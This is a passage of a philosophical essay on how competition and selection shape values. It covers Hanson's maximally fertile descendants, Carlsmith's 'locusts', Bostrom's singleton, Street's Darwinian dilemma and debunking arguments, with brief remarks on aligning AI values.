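Here c₀ is consumption per head in the present generation, c₁ is consumption per head in the next, and u is the satisfaction a person gets from consumption. All generations count equally. Someone who gave later generations less weight, for example by multiplying the terms by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, would save too little for her line to keep up. The people in the model follow what economists call the golden rule, saving at the rate that gives the highest steady consumption per head. At that rate r = n, where r is the return on the last unit saved and n is the population growth rate.

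Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Either selection is still under way or the model omits something, such as risks that strike everyone at once. Rogers gets a different answer from a model with sexual reproduction, in which a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Future benefits then lose half their weight with each generation, which implies a long-term interest rate of about 2 per cent a year. An upload's copy would inherit everything, so there would be no halving. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online discussion group, forecasts that the longer horizon of asexual reproduction will win out, leading to a future of very patient and risk-averse beings.

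None of these models requires people to know that saving helps them leave more descendants. A grandmother could save at the golden rate because she loves her grandchildren or because her church tells her to. Hanson later predicted that our descendants would know this effect of saving and save because of it.

### How fast a small advantage grows

If one person in 1,000 belongs to a type that grows 1 per cent faster per period than everyone else, the ratio of that type to the rest starts at 1 to 999 and rises by 1 per cent each period. After t periods the ratio is 1.01ᵗ/999. The two groups are equal in size when this reaches 1, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694 periods. The table shows how long a rare type takes to become half the population for other growth advantages and starting shares.

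| Growth advantage per period | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,910 periods | 13,822 periods |
| 1% | 694 periods | 1,388 periods |
| 10% | 72 periods | 145 periods |

A type that starts out a thousand times rarer takes only about twice as long, so it makes little difference that hardly anyone today wants to maximize their descendants. The length of a period matters much more. 694 periods last about 17,000 years if each is a human generation of twenty-five years, and something else would probably change history first. They last 58 years for uploads that make copies monthly.

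Like the leisure-lovers in Ivo's society, the other 999 need not become fewer. Bostrom distinguishes groups that lose their resources and disappear from groups that survive as a shrinking share of the population. He would call the second outcome a disaster too, because the faster type would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better purposes. Hanson's conclusion is milder. He thinks someone may live by her present values if she is content to, but she has to accept that people like her will be a shrinking part of the future. He applies this even to building a useful bridge, if the effort slows the growth of the builder's descendants. Choosing to build it means that more people build bridges today, but that a smaller share of future people will be the kind who do.

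### Could other values keep up?

Asta loves music and spends 1 per cent of her resources on concerts in each period, while a rival spends everything on growth. Her line falls behind by about 1 per cent a period. But if she is patient enough, she can put off the concerts, reinvest everything, leave as many successors as her rival, and rely on them to hold the concerts once there is nowhere left to settle. Until then the two lines would behave the same way, so selection would favour neither.

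Carlsmith tells a similar story about a utilitarian and a being that wants only paperclips, who gather resources by the same methods but finally use them differently. The strategy-stealing assumption, from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that good agents can always copy their rivals like this. Selection among investors gives it some support. According to Hanson's summary, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that it favours people who are as patient as possible, moderately averse to risk and accurate in their beliefs. An investor with these traits could ultimately want concerts as easily as descendants.

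However, Asta's successors might stop valuing what they were saving for. If one copy in 1,000 loses the love of music and no later copy regains it, only about half of her line will still love music after 694 rounds of copying, even if those who lost it multiply no faster than the rest. Bostrom thinks uploads could nearly eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original. He is less confident that anyone could predict how minds will change as they grow, learn and add new abilities.

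Carlsmith's locusts are a harder problem, because copying them may destroy what Asta wants. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. If Asta did the same, she would have no galaxy left for concerts. She and a rival who also wanted resources for later use could agree to slow down, since racing hurts them both. A locust would gain nothing from that deal, because it wants to burn the galaxy. This is a reason to worry less about Hanson's descendants than about locusts, since two lines that each want many descendants in the distant future can both gain from an agreement.

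Some of Carlsmith's other reasons apply to less exotic rivals. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The fastest way to grow might involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents would count as a loss in itself. They may have frail humans to protect, and they may stop to think while others act. Some values might also spread more easily by persuasion than others.

How much this matters depends partly on the physics of space travel, in which Carlsmith says he is no expert. One reader of the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that whoever reached resources in space first could defend them easily, because an attacker would have to send so much over such long distances. The reader therefore estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith also grants that he is free to pick whichever rival makes the most trouble for good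 values. It would be surprising if no imaginable value system had an advantage over ours, but the competitors who actually arise may not include the worst ones.

### Preferences that are harder to exploit

Selection may also affect how people's wants change. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2012) argues that selection favours adaptive preferences. Unlike Elster, he uses the term to mean that people tend to value their present situation more highly than they would in a different one. For example, if a teacher gives coffee mugs to 50 of 100 students, chosen at random, the owners on average ask more for a mug than the others will pay.

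Von Weizsäcker's exact definition uses q(x), the preferences a person ends up with after consuming x for a long time. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x under q(x), she also prefers y to x under q(y). If her preferences are adaptive and she is used to tea but would rather drink coffee, she will still prefer coffee once she is used to it. The definition covers any taste that grows with use, including a pianist's love of the piano. It doesn't require a hidden cause, and von Weizsäcker doesn't mean it as a criticism. Elster's fox, by contrast, turns against something he has never had, without knowing why.

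People whose tastes worked the other way would be easy to exploit. Von Weizsäcker imagines selling his piano for €500. Once it is gone, he values a piano at €700, so he buys it back. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he began, although every step seemed to him an improvement. Without the gift, he has lost €200 to the dealer, who can repeat the trick. He proves that, in his model, preferences are adaptive if and only if no series of improvements can lead back to its starting point. He thinks people with circular tastes would either learn better or, in the harsh conditions of most of human history, leave fewer surviving children.

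He supports this claim by reasoning about the past, without data. The argument shows why selection would remove tastes like the piano owner's, but not why it would favour changeable tastes over fixed ones. A person whose preferences never changed would also meet his definition, because q(x) and q(y) would be the same, and the dealer couldn't exploit her either. Vanberg's *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* makes a similar objection to another of von Weizsäcker's arguments, which infers from the stability of human behaviour that preferences must be adaptive. Vanberg objects that there are other possibilities besides adaptive preferences and their opposite.

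Adaptive preferences can also make people easier to exploit. A firm might give Asta a month's free use of a gadget that she values at 5 units a month. By the end of the month she is used to it and values it at 12, so the firm starts charging 11 and she pays. The firm has exploited her habits without leading her through a cycle of choices. Vanberg makes a related objection using alcohol and tobacco. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would rather begin a series of improvements than stay where they are. That is plausible for learning the piano, but a non-smoker may not want to acquire a taste for cigarettes, however much she would enjoy each one.

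If selection did favour von Weizsäcker's kind of preference, people in any lasting society would tend to approve of its way of life. His example is that the British, Germans and Swiss all complain about their own health care systems, but he expects large majorities in each country to vote against adopting either of the others, because people are used to the system they have. He has since built a theory of welfare economics on such preferences in *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024). Distant descendants' preference for their own arrangements would likewise be weak evidence that those arrangements were better than others.

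That doubt wouldn't apply to the descendants Hanson describes, because their final aim wouldn't depend on what they were used to. They would keep a piano, a health system or a government for as long as it helped them have more descendants.

### Runa, who knows what she wants

Runa lives in the future that Hanson predicts. She wants as many descendants as possible in the long run, and she says so. She has read about how selection made this wish common. She thinks music and friendship are worth having when they help her line grow.

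Elster would find no drive shaping such a descendant's preference without her knowledge. Colburn would ask whether she could sincerely hold the preference after learning what explains it, but she already knows the explanation and still holds it. Her ranking of each particular thing follows from her reasons, as Bovens requires. She endorses her wish whenever she examines it, which is Bruckner's test. Enoch would need to find an injustice in her history, but her ancestors may simply have had more children than their neighbours. She would want just as many descendants if she were rich, so Khader's third clause doesn't count against her.

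So Runa's preference isn't faulty on the accounts that judge a preference by how it formed in the person. If Dorsey is right that adaptation never makes a preference bad, we should expect this. An objection to Runa has to be about what she values, or about the narrowness of the process that made her values common.

#### What she values

Each generation matters to Runa only because of the next one, and she could not say what any of them is for. Her wish is empty in the same way as a chain letter that contains only an instruction to copy it, which could reach every home in the country without telling anybody anything. Parents who want grandchildren usually want them to be happy as well. Runa would choose four miserable grandchildren over three happy ones if the choice made no other difference to her line.

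This judgement about what is worth wanting differs from the mistake of non-disabled people who pity the disabled, though someone might compare the two. Many disabled people who value being disabled tell us that their lives are good for them, but Runa doesn't claim that hers is good for her. If someone asks her whether she enjoys it, she will give whatever answer best serves her lineage, since honesty is only a means for her. Her testimony about her wellbeing is therefore very weak evidence, even though she isn't deceiving herself.

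The objection applies to her aim, but her world could still contain much that we value. Carlsmith thinks we may be too quick to picture a world of locusts as empty. To spread through space, locusts must build ships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, as he thinks possible, their world would be full of conscious beings. Competition might also reward some cooperation and produce a changing variety of forms, as an ecosystem does, instead of endless copies of one. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that locusts would be kind to the weak. He suggests such a future might be about as good or bad as nature is now. Even so, he thinks we should not risk unconstrained competition, because it could plausibly be very bad.

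So a person could dislike Runa's values without being sure how bad her world would be. The dislike shows that we have no reason to welcome her values for their own sake. Whether we should do much to prevent her world depends on what else it contains.

#### How narrow the process was

Hanson describes selection as responding only to the number of descendants. If music or mercy had been twice as valuable, Runa's ancestors would have bred at the same rates and she would want the same thing. A judge who always ruled for the taller party might sometimes be right, but we could learn nothing about the law from her verdicts. This undercuts any attempt to endorse Runa's values because of the process that formed them.

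Hanson's prediction also creates a problem for his own advice. His 2023 essay urged us to free our descendants to choose what they will become, but he predicts that they will end up wanting the same thing under any kind of government or society. Respect for descendants' freedom to develop in their own way gives us little reason to endorse their values if they would end up with the same values regardless.

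Hanson could reply that a narrow process sometimes gets things right. Our ancestors needed to see where the cliff edge was, so selection gave us fairly accurate eyesight. In Hansson and Stuart's model, selection produces people who give every generation equal weight, as many moral philosophers have argued we should. So the narrowness of the process can't prove Runa wrong. But we can check our eyesight against other evidence, and we can assess the argument for equal weight without knowing who has the most children. We could check Runa's values only by asking whether having many descendants is worth wanting for its own sake, which returns us to the objection about content.

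Any case for opposing Runa has to rest on how little her values contain and on what others would lose as she grows, not on the narrowness of her values alone. Her claim to be left alone is as good as anyone's while she uses her own resources, but it doesn't include a right to every unclaimed star.

### Limiting competition

Hanson thinks the only way to avoid the outcome he predicts is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. A strong government covering the whole of civilization would have to prevent almost every change that affects who reproduces. It would succeed only until that civilization met aliens who were still evolving. Until then, he expects the civilization would slowly rot, holding on to its inherited values while its influence fell further below what it could have been. He doesn't think this is worth it.

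Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they still have conscious lives and enjoy things for their own sake, and he sees two ways to protect them. One is to prevent rival types from arising, but he thinks this can't be the main policy. New types may come from learning and from combining abilities, as well as from copying errors, so a society would have to ban most experimentation to be sure of stopping them. He calls such a society fossilized. Some people alive today would also copy themselves without limit if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

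The other way is to change how fast each type grows. If Runa's line would grow by 2 per cent a period and Asta's by 1 per cent, a levy of 1 per cent a period on Runa's resources would make their growth rates almost equal, and Runa's share would hardly change. The authorities needn't eliminate Runa's type, which may be useful to everyone else. Bostrom doubts that private spending would achieve the same result. A million people might each be glad to know that music lovers will exist in the far future, but none would pay towards it, because one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference.

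One country could not sustain such a levy alone, just as it could not sustain a tax on outsourcing. It would take a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement. To keep control over distant colonies, a singleton might build into every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It would then be deciding what descendants want, which procedural endorsers wished to avoid.

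Hanson's remarks about mobs and governments suggest another difficulty. If the singleton subsidized music, selection would favour people who played for the subsidy and people who were good at influencing the officials who awarded it. The future might be full of concerts given by musicians who cared only about their descendants. That might satisfy someone who wants there to be music, but not someone who wants there to be people who love it.

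Carlsmith's proposal is narrower. He thinks the best futures would require much constraint on competition, at least from locust-like values. That could mean forbidding anyone to create such agents, and perhaps limiting space settlement, reproduction, new technology or the build-up of weapons. He finds this frightening too, and compares it with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The people who imposed the limits might be tyrants, or might act like a guild that keeps out anyone better. They would also need great foresight, because selection happens at many levels at once and agents who want power as a means can easily come to want it for itself.

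Bostrom shares the worry about tyranny. A singleton would reduce some risks but might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He treats the question of what to promote now as separate from his argument.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that successful limits on competition would produce a future worth 90 out of 100, failed limits would produce a tyranny worth 10, and unlimited competition would produce a future worth 40. Limits are then the better bet if they have more than a 37.5 per cent chance of success. If unlimited competition would produce a future worth only 20, they need more than a 12.5 per cent chance. So people who agree about how likely governments are to succeed may still disagree about limits, because they disagree about whether a world of locusts would be like nature or like a desert.

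A society that limits itself may also lose to expanding alien civilizations, if any are within reach. Hanson expects that we will meet them eventually, whereas Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be none close enough to matter.

It also matters morally whether the limits apply before or after such minds exist. A law against designing minds like Runa's would resemble diverting Carlsmith's boulder from the button that creates Sally, since it would prevent someone from coming into existence without wronging anyone who already exists. Once Runa exists, a government may tax her line for the resources it takes from others, but erasing her or rewriting her wish would violate her claim to be left alone. If Bostrom is right that some people would already copy themselves without limit, the limits would also restrain some people alive now.

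## Our own values, which competition also shaped

Critics who say that Runa's life is missing something will probably mention friendship, mercy or music. But our liking for these has a history too. Natural selection left our ancestors with a concern for children, allies and fair dealing, and if Morris is right about farmers, rivalry between societies shaped what people later thought about kings and slaves. The critics discount Runa's values because competition formed them, but she can reply that competition also formed the values they use to criticise her. If that kind of origin defeats her values, it seems to defeat theirs as well, including their judgement that her future would be bleak.

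### Street's dilemma

An evolutionary debunking argument is an attempt to discredit values by appealing to their evolutionary origin. The best-known version is in Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against realists, who hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone feels or thinks about them, even after reflection.

Street's first premise is that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to jump off a cliff, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few offspring. People almost everywhere think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to help those who have groomed them. Street thinks we inherited simpler tendencies from which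 our opinions grew, rather than the opinions themselves. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. She thinks that if we had evolved like lions, our considered morality would be very different.

Street then asks realists how selection is related to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and goes wherever the wind and tides push it. The boat might arrive by luck, but most of our value judgements are probably wrong. A realist could reply that we have steered the boat by reflecting on our values. Street answers that we can only assess some value judgements in the light of others, so if selection distorted all of them, the judgements we rely on when we reflect are distorted too.

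Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about what is valuable. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is poor science. People who felt bound to return favours gained allies, which explains why the feeling spread whether or not we should return them. The tracking account also has trouble explaining our tendency to treat outsiders worse than our own group. Many of us now think this tendency is a mistake, so we can't explain it as a perception of the truth. It is easy to explain as a habit that directed help towards relatives and people likely to repay it.

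Realists have defended themselves against Street's dilemma in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the tracking account fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one of Street's two options is open to the realist whether a particular claim about value is true or false, so her dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. A third response, which the course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes as common, is that the argument would also imply that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, which many people find absurd. Street, however, thinks her dilemma does extend to reasons for belief.

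She also says that the problem is "not distinctly Darwinian, but much larger". Any cause can raise it if it has shaped enough of our values and the best explanation of how it did so doesn't assume that those values are true. Rivalry between societies could meet both conditions. Morris's explanation of why farmers approved of kings doesn't assume that kings were good, and he explains our disapproval in the same way.

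Street's own solution is to give up realism. On the kind of view she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has one would survive scrutiny in light of her other value judgements. Selection supplied the attitudes we start from, but it couldn't have pushed us away from a truth independent of them, because on this view there is no such truth. People can still make mistakes. For example, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that opinion would not survive his own reflection.

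This rescues our values, but also Runa's. Her wish for descendants fits everything else she cares about, so on this view she has reason to pursue them. We could still oppose her, for reasons that are as good for us as hers are for her, but we couldn't say she has overlooked anything.

Street accepts similar results for pain. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. She finds it implausible that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it, though he should still let the leg heal so that he can walk. By the same reasoning, once Marit the lawyer had edited out her love of the cello, music would give her no reason to want that love back.

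### What a debunking argument takes away

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what debunking arguments would mean for people who have to decide which values to give AI systems. They treat such an argument as an undercutting defeater, like learning that a belief came from a pill designed to produce it. A successful argument would weaken our justification for believing that mercy is valuable, but it wouldn't show that mercy is worthless.

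Some arguments against our values target only particular ones, such as our desire for retribution or our habit of putting our own species first. If one of these succeeds, we can check the value it undermines against our other values. Street's argument covers nearly everything we value, and Dale and Saad regard such sweeping arguments as probably the least plausible. Someone who hears a proof that almost all her beliefs about right and wrong are unjustified may reasonably doubt the proof.

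Debunking arguments also differ in how large an error they suggest, from values that may be catastrophically wrong to values that are roughly right but use crude categories. Dale and Saad add that a successful argument may oblige us to take seriously outlooks that we had dismissed. So Runa's reply gives us reason to take her view more seriously, but no positive reason to think that descendants are the only thing worth wanting.

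They also doubt that views like Street's are completely safe. Suppose a woman thinks wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this opinion if she learned that her ancestors acquired it in times of famine. On Street's kind of view, what she should do depends on what would survive her reflection, so evidence about the famines is evidence against her opinion.

### Optimism about the long-term future

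Longtermists think we should give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future, and most of them think that preventing human extinction is one of the best things we can do for it. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, replies that nobody can reach this conclusion without many judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor undermines. A longtermist has to weigh how wild animals fare, whether digital minds will suffer, which civilisation might replace ours, and considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Natural selection never favoured people for getting these questions right. Buhler concludes that we should be agnostic about which actions are good for the far future.

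Three weeks later, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), Buhler suggested that people who felt humanity's future was worth having may have had more children, whether or not they were right, and that this might explain the optimism. He calls the resulting argument valid but doesn't claim that it is strong, and he points out that it wouldn't support pessimism either.

One reader, Cody, objected that nobody had shown such beliefs to be heritable or that selection had ever favoured them. It is easy to make up a similar story for any belief, including the opposite one, since pessimists might notice dangers that optimists miss. Many people also feel that creating an extra happy person is neither good nor bad, which is surprising if evolution made us keen on ever more people. Buhler answered that he was comparing only people who have opinions about the far future, and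 that "save humanity" seems more likely to spread than its opposite. Another reader, Richard, who wrote the post *It's Not Wise to be Clueless*, objected that if judgement calls can't justify beliefs, we can't even justify believing in the external world. Buhler replied that he was only asking whether these particular calls are reliable.

Cody seems to have the stronger argument about evolution, because debunking a belief takes more than a plausible story. But Buhler is right that optimists still need to explain why their judgement calls are any good. He also discusses avoiding those calls by keeping humanity going so that wiser descendants can decide whether its survival was a good thing. As he notes, this assumes that their verdict will be correct. Competition makes that harder to assume, because we could predict how Runa's contemporaries would vote on whether humanity should continue.

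### Hanson's dream time

Hanson worries about our values for almost the opposite reason. He calls our age a "dream time", in which people are unusually rich and behave in ways that are unusually bad for sustaining themselves and their cultures. Our wealth is certainly unusual. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, writes that from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE better technology led to more people, not better lives. Whether the wealth will last is disputed. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian calls all of Malthus's premises at least a little wrong and expects living standards to keep rising, barring something like a nuclear war. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson's earlier posts, lists ways humanity might stay above subsistence and warns against calling an outcome inevitable because one can't think of an exception.

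In his more recent writing, Hanson calls the problem cultural drift. In a passage quoted by a reader on Overcoming Bias, he says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones and then a single elite world culture. Famine and war used to destroy cultures with harmful habits, but "cultures hardly ever die anymore", and people admire activists who change a culture's values for reasons unrelated to its survival. Elsewhere on the blog, he contrasts norms with technology. One farmer can try a new plough and see what happens, but a community shares its norms, so selection acts on them only when whole communities grow or die.

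Hanson thinks that as people became richer and safer, their values drifted back toward attitudes that came naturally to foragers, including the belief that we must cooperate to protect our precious shared values from dangerous competition. He replies on Overcoming Bias that today's values are changing so fast that they are "not so precious". He expects capitalism to correct the drift eventually, perhaps after a painful period in which insular, fertile groups like the Amish replace our civilisation. He thinks we would have to combine something like open inquiry with habits that help a culture last in order to preserve it. His suggestions include governments run for profit and investors who pay parents to raise profitable children.

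Falling birth rates are his most striking evidence. Imagine that 99 people in every 100 belong to a culture with about 1.5 children per woman, so each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before. The other person belongs to a sect that doubles every generation. After five generations, the 99 have become about 18 and the one has become 32, so the sect makes up nearly two thirds of the population.

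Street worries that selection shaped our values, while Hanson worries that it has largely stopped shaping them. They could both be right, since values that drift without selection are no more likely to be correct than values shaped by it. But Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture last, which is a different standard from Street's. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that calling drift bad requires strong value assumptions of its own, and that selection may push people towards worse behaviour. Hanson can partly answer that values need people to hold them, so a culture that can't last will lose its good values along with its bad ones. This is a good reason to want our values to be able to survive, but it doesn't make survival the measure of which values are good.

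Abundance can still distort values, as hardship can when it stops people from wanting what would be good for them. Ruben, a rich man in a safe country, thinks that nobody should hit a child. He also spends his evenings on a gambling app, which he says relaxes him, and he admires schools that set no exams. If someone tells him that being rich and safe makes it easier for him to be gentle, he can agree and be glad of it. If he learns that the app's designers adjusted its near-misses to keep him playing, he may come to see his enjoyment as a craving. This is the kind of covert influence that Colburn found in the cinema audience, and here it came from abundance. The schools show a subtler problem, which is that wealth can stop people from discovering that what they want is bad. Ruben's children will inherit money however badly they read, so he may never find out whether the schools work.

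Much of what Hanson calls drift may be more like Ruben's gentleness. One commenter on Overcoming Bias described it as a move away from irrational norms that societies no longer need to succeed. On this view, a rule that forbade women to inherit land may have helped farming villages win wars, and dropping it now is no mistake. We can't tell from Hanson's evidence about selection which changes are like this, because he counts a change as harmful if it makes a culture less likely to last, whatever else it does for the people in it.

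### Agreement from different starting points

One reply to Runa is that some values survive scrutiny from many starting points. Stoics, Buddhists, Confucians and utilitarians disagree about much, but they all condemn cruelty for fun. If people who began so far apart reach the same conclusion, their agreement seems to be evidence for it.

Agreement among traditions is better evidence if each reached its answer independently and is more reliable than chance. Suppose four traditions answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If all four agree, and we had no opinion before, we should be about 84 per cent sure that they are right. If three of them had copied the fourth, we should be only 60 per cent sure. If each is right only half the time, their agreement is no evidence, however many there are. Street claims that realists are in this last position.

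For AI systems, Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of members with very different outlooks, which may act only when most or all of them agree. The hope is that an argument that misleads one member won't persuade the others. As a first example, they propose adjusting three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common sense. That would protect against errors peculiar to one theory, but perhaps not against an error that all three copies had absorbed in training. All human traditions descend from the same primates, so human debates have the same weakness if selection gave everyone the same bias.

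Agreement among separate lineages would be better evidence. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems could come to share human values through convergent evolution, because some values help any agent to flourish, provided that the agents live in a society where cooperation still benefits everyone. But convergence can result from a shared environment, as when sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to move through water. Separate lineages might likewise all come to value keeping promises because promise-keepers prosper wherever creatures trade. That would show that the value is useful, as the villagers' rule about late marriage was, but we would still have to ask whether it is good.

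The values that best survive this objection are ones that people reached against the pressure of selection, such as concern for foreigners. On Street's account, selection favoured caring less about foreigners. Street could rightly say that people came to this concern by applying other inherited values, such as their dislike of suffering. But selection for group loyalty can't be the reason they condemn caring less about foreigners.

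Descendants could use this reply only if they kept some variety. Uploads who were mostly copies of about 1,000 people would have few different starting points, so their agreement would be weak evidence for their values. Hanson predicts that every lineage will end up wanting descendants, so Runa would find plenty of agreement, but he expects that agreement whether or not descendants are worth wanting. The reply would help her contemporaries more in defending a value that some lineages held even though it slowed their growth.

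### Room to try alternatives

People who live well above subsistence can also test their values by trying others. A woman can leave her parents' church for ten years, join a commune, find that she hates it and go back, with little risk of starving. Early farmers who gave up farming risked losing their land to neighbours who hadn't. When the lawyers in the em economy removed their interest in music, they lost the chance to find out whether the edit was wise.

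This is a difference between us and descendants under severe competition, and it doesn't depend on assuming that our values are better. Street's point about contaminated tools is still a problem, because the woman judges the commune by tastes that selection helped to form. But she also gains new tastes and information, as the women outside Mahabubnagar did.

Hanson objects that this kind of trial doesn't work for shared norms. One couple can decide not to divorce, but they can't find out what it is like to live where nobody divorces. And if most educated people now share one culture, they have the means to try many ways of life but fewer to choose from. He is probably right on both counts, which suggests that wealth is most useful to people who also protect variety. But the remedy needn't be to let cultures die. A country can observe how its neighbours' divorce laws affect them and ask the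 people who live under those laws, including those who have moved from one country to another, whereas selection shows only which countries grew.

Ruben's case shows the limit of the reply. He has had every opportunity to compare schools and hasn't bothered, because a mistake wouldn't hurt him. So slack helps people who use it, but it gives no special authority to values someone holds merely because they are comfortable.

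It would help some descendants as well. People in a rich future, or in one where an agreement limits copying, could try alternatives, as we can, and we would have no more reason to discount their values than our own. Descendants living at subsistence would lack the resources to try alternatives.

### Losing some standing without losing all of it

The last reply is that a value's origin can weaken it without destroying its standing. Suppose a mother is 90 per cent sure that her own children matter more than a stranger's, and equally sure that it is wrong to rob foreigners. She then learns that selection would have given people her feeling about their children whether or not it was right. If she has no other grounds for that opinion, she should become much less sure of it. She has less reason to doubt her opinion about robbing foreigners, because selection, if it affected that opinion at all,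 would have pushed her the other way.

On this reply, Runa is partly right about our values. We can't base their authority on our having developed them freely, and we should be less confident of any value that competition would have produced anyway. But the same method casts more doubt on her values. Competition explains nearly everything she wants, and she has no independent values with which to correct its influence, while ours are an inconsistent mix from many sources, so we can check some against others.

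Losing confidence in a value also needn't mean changing it quickly. Dale and Saad think AI systems that meet debunking arguments should err towards changing their values too little. If a safe system keeps its values too long, people can correct it later, but if it wrongly abandons them, it may do something irreversible. The same caution would suit a generation that is thinking of giving up mercy because it has read about mercy's origins. Runa could also take the advice and keep her wish, but the advice makes sense only for someone whose present values are at least tolerable to live with, and her critics deny that hers are.

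Because standing comes in degrees, the values of descendants under competition can have some of it. We learn little from an uploaded lawyer's love of long hours, since employers would have copied only people who had it. If she also refuses to lie for clients and loses work as a result, competition didn't give her that scruple, and we should consider it as seriously as we would one of our own. Losing work doesn't by itself show that she is right, because a value that puts its holder at a disadvantage can survive through drift as well as through good judgement, so we would have to ask for her reasons. There will be fewer people like her as wages approach subsistence.
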